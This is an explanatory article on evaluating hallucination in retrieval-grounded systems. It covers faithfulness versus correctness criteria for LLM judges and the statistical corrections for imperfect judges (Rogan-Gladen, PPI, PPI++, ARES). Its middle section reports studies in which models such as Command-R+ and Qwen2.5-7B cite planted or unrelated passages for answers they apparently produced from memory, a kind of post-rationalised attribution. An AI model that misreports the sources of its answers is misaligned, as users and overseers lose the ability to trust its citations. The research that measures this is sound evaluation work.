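The kappas for the faithfulness instruction compare the judges' labels for faithfulness with the human grader's labels for factual correctness. GPT-5.4's 381 "false positives" are therefore errors only if the aim is to measure factual correctness. GPT-5.4 had been told to flag unsupported claims, and many of these answers probably contained some. Claude Opus 4.7 may have agreed with the grader because it accepted claims that were true but unsupported, which the instruction told it to flag. If so, it would be the worse of the two for measuring faithfulness. Only human labels for faithfulness could settle this, and Valjakka and colleagues leave those to future work.

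Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found clearer evidence that judges can put their own knowledge ahead of the reference. They replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asked judges to grade answers against them. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing. Judges often rejected answers that matched the wrong reference. Step-by-step reasoning, examples and more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

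Those replacements were random and often absurd, such as someone who had never played football for a question about a goalkeeper. With plausible wrong answers, which are more like the errors in a real archive, GPT-4o still scored 77.1%. Newer judges can do much better. GPT-5's score fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% with the random replacements.

This matters for grounded systems because their sources can be wrong or out of date. A judge that uses outside information about the invented company's true revenue, €421 million, might flag an answer of €412 million even though the annual report supports it. The measured hallucination rate would then count faithful copies of the source's errors as well as unfaithful answers.

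### What carries over to grounded systems

The gap between the two criteria is probably narrower in a grounded system than in this study, though the study gives no figure for such systems. A one-word reference supports hardly anything, while a retrieved passage may well mention that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. A system told to keep to its documents should also add fewer details than a small model answering from memory.

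Valjakka and colleagues criticise the faithfulness criterion only for tests meant to measure correctness, and they accept that faithfulness is often the right target when a system answers from documents. In that setting, the correctness instruction could lead a grader to make the opposite error and accept a true detail from the model's memory. A hospital might want that detail flagged because nothing in the patient's record supports it.

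The correctness criterion also relies on the reference being right. With the faulty annual report, the formula flags €412 million because it is false and €421 million because it contradicts the report, so no figure for 2025 revenue could pass. The formula is close to the legal study's combined definition in this respect.

In other evaluations too, the definition can easily change without anyone noticing. Both instructions produce a yes-or-no label called "hallucination", and the resulting percentage doesn't show which instruction the judge received. Even knowing the exact wording isn't enough to interpret a rate, since GPT-5.4 flagged 86% of the answers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 49% when given the same instruction. Human labels are a useful check only if the graders used the definition that the judge is supposed to apply.

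The judges disagreed with the grader more often on long answers, which matters for grounded systems because they often write several paragraphs. With the correctness instruction, the three best judges disagreed with the grader on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. Agreement was also low on answers cut off by a length limit, which made up more than a quarter of the 900. The graders agreed with each other less on these answers too, but the drop was much smaller.

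### Was the answer produced from the cited document?

Both criteria compare an answer with a text or with the world. Some researchers use "faithful" in a third sense, for a citation to a document that the model actually used. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the document supports the claim. *Citation faithfulness* also requires that the document had a causal effect on the claim.

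Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves a page that says it is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the page. It may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then looked for a page to cite, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalisation*.

They tested for it in Command-R+, a Cohere model built to answer with citations. The questions came from web users, and the sources were Wikipedia passages.

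1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered Carl Weathers and cited two of them.
2. The researchers copied the cited words, "Carl Weathers", onto the end of a different passage. In this example it was about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answered the same question again with the altered passage among its sources.
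4. If the same words reappeared in the answer, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for them.

The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage alongside the original two. The overall results depended on which kind of passage received the words:

| Altered passage | Words reappeared in the answer | Model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
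| Relevant, but not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before for another statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The 57% is how often the model cited a planted passage, not the share of its ordinary citations that are post-rationalised, so the experiment doesn't support the abstract's claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. In the *Rocky* example, the two original citations may have been genuine. Wallat and colleagues also recognise that a relevant passage might come close to supporting the claim once it contains the right name. The 12% for unrelated passages is therefore the clearest evidence of citing by matching words.

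*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a stricter format and a control. Each sentence could have only one citation, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping a good one. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited his biography. When the researchers added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

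This happened for 145 of 1,123 cited sentences (12.9%) on three sets of questions answered from Wikipedia. On questions from RAGTruth the rate was only 2.9%, so it depends heavily on the material. Three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search for correct answers did no better, and one did slightly worse.

As a control, Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test without the planted words. The control did not change these results, but it shows how misleading the third type of passage can be. When they counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited such passages in 79% to 90% of cases after planting. Without planting, it cited them in every case, because they had chosen passages that it already cited. Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations for the planted words, which should avoid most of this problem, but they ran no such control.

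Khan and Bhuyan also point out a more charitable reading. The planted words are in the passage, so a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The two haven't checked by hand how often that explanation fits.

### Why the text can't show it

A careful grader can catch some of these citations, such as the Nixon passage, which doesn't support the claim that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed. The citation to the Berlin page passes a check of support whether the model read the page or remembered the answer. A labeller sees the same question, page and answer in both cases, so better graders, more graders or a stronger judge can't separate them. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) makes the same point about automatic checks, which can establish that a source could support a claim but not that it caused the claim.

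Wallat and colleagues gathered indirect evidence by changing the sources and running the system again. Their test assumes that the extra words don't alter how the model arrives at its answer. In their preprint, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), they accept that only examining the model's internal states could verify this assumption.

Van Dort and Heuss examined those states in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model the same question with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and an irrelevant one, then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which made the model add a citation. Whether it added one depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The signals at the point where the model produced the answer were not among the most influential. This suggests that citation depends partly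 on matching names, separately from how the model finds the answer. The evidence comes from one small model and very simple questions, and it doesn't show that the model answered without using the document.

How the model produced its answer matters little to a reader who only wants to verify that Berlin is the capital, since the page supports the claim either way. It matters more when sources change. If the company corrects its annual report to €421 million, a system that reads the report will give the new figure, while one that answers from memory may still give €412 million. Developers can test for this by editing a figure in the source and asking again.

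## Estimating a rate from an imperfect judge

A judge can label 10,000 answers cheaply, but its count can be badly wrong, as GPT-4o's was at TREC. Evaluators can correct the count by having people label a few hundred of the same answers and comparing the two sets of labels. With a poor judge, the corrected rate can have a wider margin of error than an estimate from the human labels alone.

### A correction from medical screening

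Medical tests miss some patients and wrongly flag some healthy people. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for both errors. It uses the test's *sensitivity*, which for a judge is the share of hallucinated answers it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of sound answers it passes.

Let *π* be the true hallucination rate and *p* the share of answers that the judge flags. The flags fall on hallucinated answers that the judge catches and on sound answers that it flags by mistake:

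$$p=\text{sens}\cdot\pi+(1-\text{spec})(1-\pi)$$

Solving for *π* gives

$$\pi=\frac{p+\text{spec}-1}{\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1}$$

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.92:

| Share flagged | Corrected rate | Flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 16.1% | 37% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 77% |
| 8% | 0% | 100% |

At a hallucination rate of 18%, the missed hallucinations and the false flags nearly cancel out. At 10%, most of the flags are false, as often happens when hallucinations are rare.

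Low corrected rates therefore depend heavily on the specificity. With 10% flagged, the corrected rate is zero if the specificity is 0.90 and 6.3% if it is 0.94. The sensitivity matters much less. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.80 only lowers the corrected rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Measuring a specificity of 0.92 to within two percentage points takes about 700 labelled sound answers, more than many teams have.

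The corrected rate can be negative if the judge flags a smaller share of answers than its measured false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often pairs of reviewers' comments make similar points, and replaces negative results with zero. This happens when the judge flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs, but that cutoff was estimated from only 94 labelled pairs, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

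Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the method for producing negative estimates and for treating the test's error rates as known. Newer interval formulas include the uncertainty in those rates.

The correction fails if the judge flags hallucinated and sound answers equally often, because the denominator is then zero. It also fails if the judge flags nothing, because the formula then can't produce a rate above zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the judge reported none.

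### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, present a method (PPI) that doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Write each label as 1 for hallucinated and 0 for sound. The estimate is the judge's rate on the large set plus the average of the human label minus the judge's label on the small set:

$$\hat\pi=\text{judge's rate}_{\text{large}}+\text{average}(\text{human}-\text{judge})_{\text{small}}$$

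If the small set is a random sample of the same kind of answers, the judge's average error is the same in both sets, apart from sampling error. Adding the second term therefore cancels the judge's average error.

For example, a judge flags 10% of 10,000 answers. People and the judge both label another 300:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flag | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| People pass | 24 | 261 | 285 |
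| Total | 33 | 267 | 300 |

The average difference is (6 − 24)/300, or −6%, so the estimate is 10% − 6% = 4%. Its 95% margin of error combines the sampling error in both sets. The judge disagreed with people on 30 of the 300 answers, or 10%, which gives

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times 0.90}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.10-0.06^2}{300}}\approx 3.6\text{ points}$$

The 300 human labels alone give an estimate of 15/300, or 5%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Adding the judge's 10,000 labels made the estimate less precise.

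This happens because the second term depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. They disagreed on 30 answers, whereas people flagged only 15, so the average disagreement is harder to estimate than the hallucination rate. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), PPI can be worse than human labels alone when the variance of the judge's labels is more than twice their covariance with the human labels. Here the variance is about four times the covariance. If the judge had made only three errors of each kind, the margin would have been about 1.7 points.

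The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse on the same data, giving 3.1% with a margin of about 6.3 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen when both samples are large.

### Giving the judge less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve the problem of the widened interval by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight *λ*:

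$$\hat\pi=\text{human rate}_{\text{small}}+\lambda\,(\text{judge's rate}_{\text{large}}-\text{judge's rate}_{\text{small}})$$

A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 is ordinary PPI. The method chooses the weight that minimises the variance. In the example, the judge flagged 10% of the large set and 11% of the small one:

| Weight | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 2.5 points |
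| 0.25 (about the best) | 4.75% | 2.3 points |
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.6 points |

With the best weight, the 10,000 judge labels improve the estimate about as much as 45 more human labels would. If the judge flags nothing, as with the transaction agents, it contributes nothing and the estimate is the rate from the human labels.

A better judge makes each human label much more valuable. If the judge has labelled a very large set and its labels have a correlation *ρ* with the human ones, each human label is worth 1/(1 − *ρ*²) labels without the judge. For yes-or-no labels, *ρ* equals kappa when people and the judge flag the same share of answers. At a kappa of 0.75, which Claude Opus 4.7 reached in the experiment with two definitions, 300 human labels would be worth nearly 700. At a kappa of 0.36, roughly that of the judge in the example, they would be worth about 345.

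The guarantee that weighting never does worse than human labels alone holds for large samples. With few human labels, the weight itself is uncertain, and the gain can disappear.

PPI also needs both sets of labels to use the same unit. If people label claims but the published rate counts answers, the simplest solution is to convert both sets to answer-level labels first. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to a similar mismatch in search, where people label single documents but the score is for a whole query.

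### ARES

ARES was an early tool for applying PPI to grounded systems. Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, describe how it works:

1. A language model writes questions and answers about passages from the system's own documents. The software drops a question if a search for it doesn't return its passage first.
2. The software creates bad examples by pairing passages with answers from elsewhere, and by having the model write answers that contradict the passage.
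3. These examples train three small judges. One checks whether the retrieved passage is relevant, one whether the answer is faithful to it, and one whether the answer is relevant to the question.
4. The judges label a sample of each system's output, and PPI corrects the scores with about 150 to 300 human-labelled examples.

Most of the tests covered relevance, not faithfulness. The team mixed good and bad examples to simulate nine systems with success rates from 70% to 90%. With 300 human labels, Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings and the true order was 0.78 to 1.0, compared with 0.44 to 0.94 for RAGAS. With only 100 labels, tau fell to 0.44 in one test. For real systems, the 95% intervals averaged 7.4 points wide for passage relevance and 6.1 for answer relevance.

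For faithfulness, the team used two sets of answers that Rashkin and colleagues' graders had labelled:

| | Conversations | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 707 | 510 |
| Human labels given to ARES | 200 | 200 |
| Faithful, by the graders' labels | 45.8% | 85.9% |
| Faithful, by ARES's estimate | 47.8% | 83.5% |
| Answers the judge labelled correctly | 62.5% | 84.0% |

The table doesn't support Saad-Falcon and colleagues' conclusion that ARES can reliably distinguish faithful from hallucinated answers. A judge that called every news summary faithful would have been right more often than theirs. The estimates were within 2.4 points of the graders' rates, but 200 randomly sampled human labels alone would typically be off by only about 3.5 points for the conversations and 2.5 for the summaries. The result shows that PPI can produce a close estimate even with a weak judge, but not that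 this judge added much to the human labels.

### When human labels alone do better

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the Rogan-Gladen interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both samples. They tested it in simulations with 1,000 answers labelled by the judge and 200 by people. Intervals calculated from the judge's raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

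They also worked out when the correction works better than using the same human labels for a direct count. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula requires both to be above about 0.85 when the true hallucination rate is 50%, which is the easiest case, and above about 0.96 when it is 5%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

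Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Only six of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model would have reduced the number of human labels needed, and none would have done so on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its count would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct count. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

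Both results are for the Rogan-Gladen correction. PPI++ would avoid most of the loss by giving a poor judge little weight, but the judge would then add little to the estimate. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) also found little gain, using a different statistical model. They had 200 human-labelled answers from a retrieval system and added 5,000 labels from GPT-4o mini. This narrowed the 95% interval for the share of correct answers only from 12.5 to 11.5 points, about as much as 35 more human labels would have.

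A team can also get a more accurate estimate from the same number of human labels without using a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its reported confidence and checked a random sample from each group, in proportion to the group's size. With 200 labels, the estimate of its accuracy was typically off by 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. The method works even if the reported confidence is too high, as long as it separates better answers from worse ones.

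### Error rates that differ between systems

Measuring the judge's errors once and reusing them avoids the work of labelling a fresh sample for every system. ARES does this, and needed 300 labels for nine imitation systems instead of 150 for each. But if the same labelled answers are used for every system, ordinary PPI adds the same number to every score and can't change the ranking.

Reusing a labelled set also causes errors when its hallucination rate differs from that of the system being measured. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.92, and a system hallucinates in 5% of its answers. The judge flags 11.1% of them. The human labels come from a collection selected to contain many errors, where people flag 35% of the answers and the judge flags 29.7%. PPI adds the 5.3-point difference to 11.1% to get 16.4%, more than three times the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen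 correction gives the correct 5%, which is Lee and colleagues' main reason for preferring it.

That advantage depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity for both sets of answers. Von Däniken and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini accepted 32% of the wrong answers from a system using Qwen3.5 but 43% of those from one using Apertus. The Qwen system was slightly more accurate, at around 33% to Apertus's 30%, but the judge scored Apertus higher, at 57% to 52%. Correcting Apertus's score with the error rates measured on Qwen would give 40%, which would wrongly put Apertus well ahead.

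Some of those "wrong" answers may have been right, because the reference labels required an exact match, down to capital letters. The judge may have been right to accept different wording, but a correction based on those labels would still count its decisions as errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives one reason a judge's error rates differ between models. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and models from the same company tend to share mistakes. In that study, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own family. The paper recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model.

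Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how far wrong a shared correction can go. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on multiple-choice biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw counts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
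| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the judge's error much worse and produced an interval that excluded the true lead. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch. PPI++ got the direction of the lead right, but its interval also excluded the true value.

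Testing whether the judge's error rates differ between models isn't always enough. On mathematics questions, the judge's performance on the two models did not differ significantly, and the models were almost exactly tied. The shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded a tie.

Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes a judge's results report:

- whether the rate is raw or corrected, and by which method
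- how many human labels the correction used, and whether systems shared them
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals
- which sources of uncertainty the final interval includes

### Errors in the human labels

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that graders either agree or have settled their disagreements by a fixed rule. Otherwise the correction still works, but it estimates how many answers the graders would have flagged rather than how many are hallucinated.

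Suppose 5% of answers are hallucinated, and graders miss one in five of these but never flag a sound answer. PPI and the Rogan-Gladen correction will both converge on 4%. If the graders also flag 2% of the sound answers, both methods will converge on 5.9%. More labels of the same kind only narrow the interval around the wrong number. RAGTruth's original labels missed many hallucinations and would have led to this kind of error.

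Mistakes that graders share with the judge are harder to notice. In the example with 300 labels, people and the judge disagreed on 30. If the graders had seen the judge's labels first and switched to them in half of each kind of disagreement, they would have flagged 24 answers instead of 15. PPI would then give 7%, with a margin of 2.6 points, instead of 4% with a margin of 3.6. The interval is narrower only because the graders copied some of the judge's mistakes. Graders who label answers for a correction should therefore not see the judge's labels first.

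Replacing the human graders with a stronger model has a similar effect. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 500 GPT-4 labels instead of human ones, Kendall's tau fell by 0.05 to 0.17 in five of six tests and stayed the same in the sixth. The intervals were still only 7 to 9 points wide, but they no longer measured the distance from human judgment.

A second correction can deal with careless mistakes. Experts relabel a random part of the graders' sample, and the team corrects the graders' rate the same way it corrected the judge's. The final margin must then include the sampling error from the experts' set, which is usually the smallest of the three sets. This doesn't help with ambiguous answers, because experts disagree on them too. For those, the team has to decide whose judgment the rate should represent, such as a majority of three trained graders following written rules, and label the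 sample that way.
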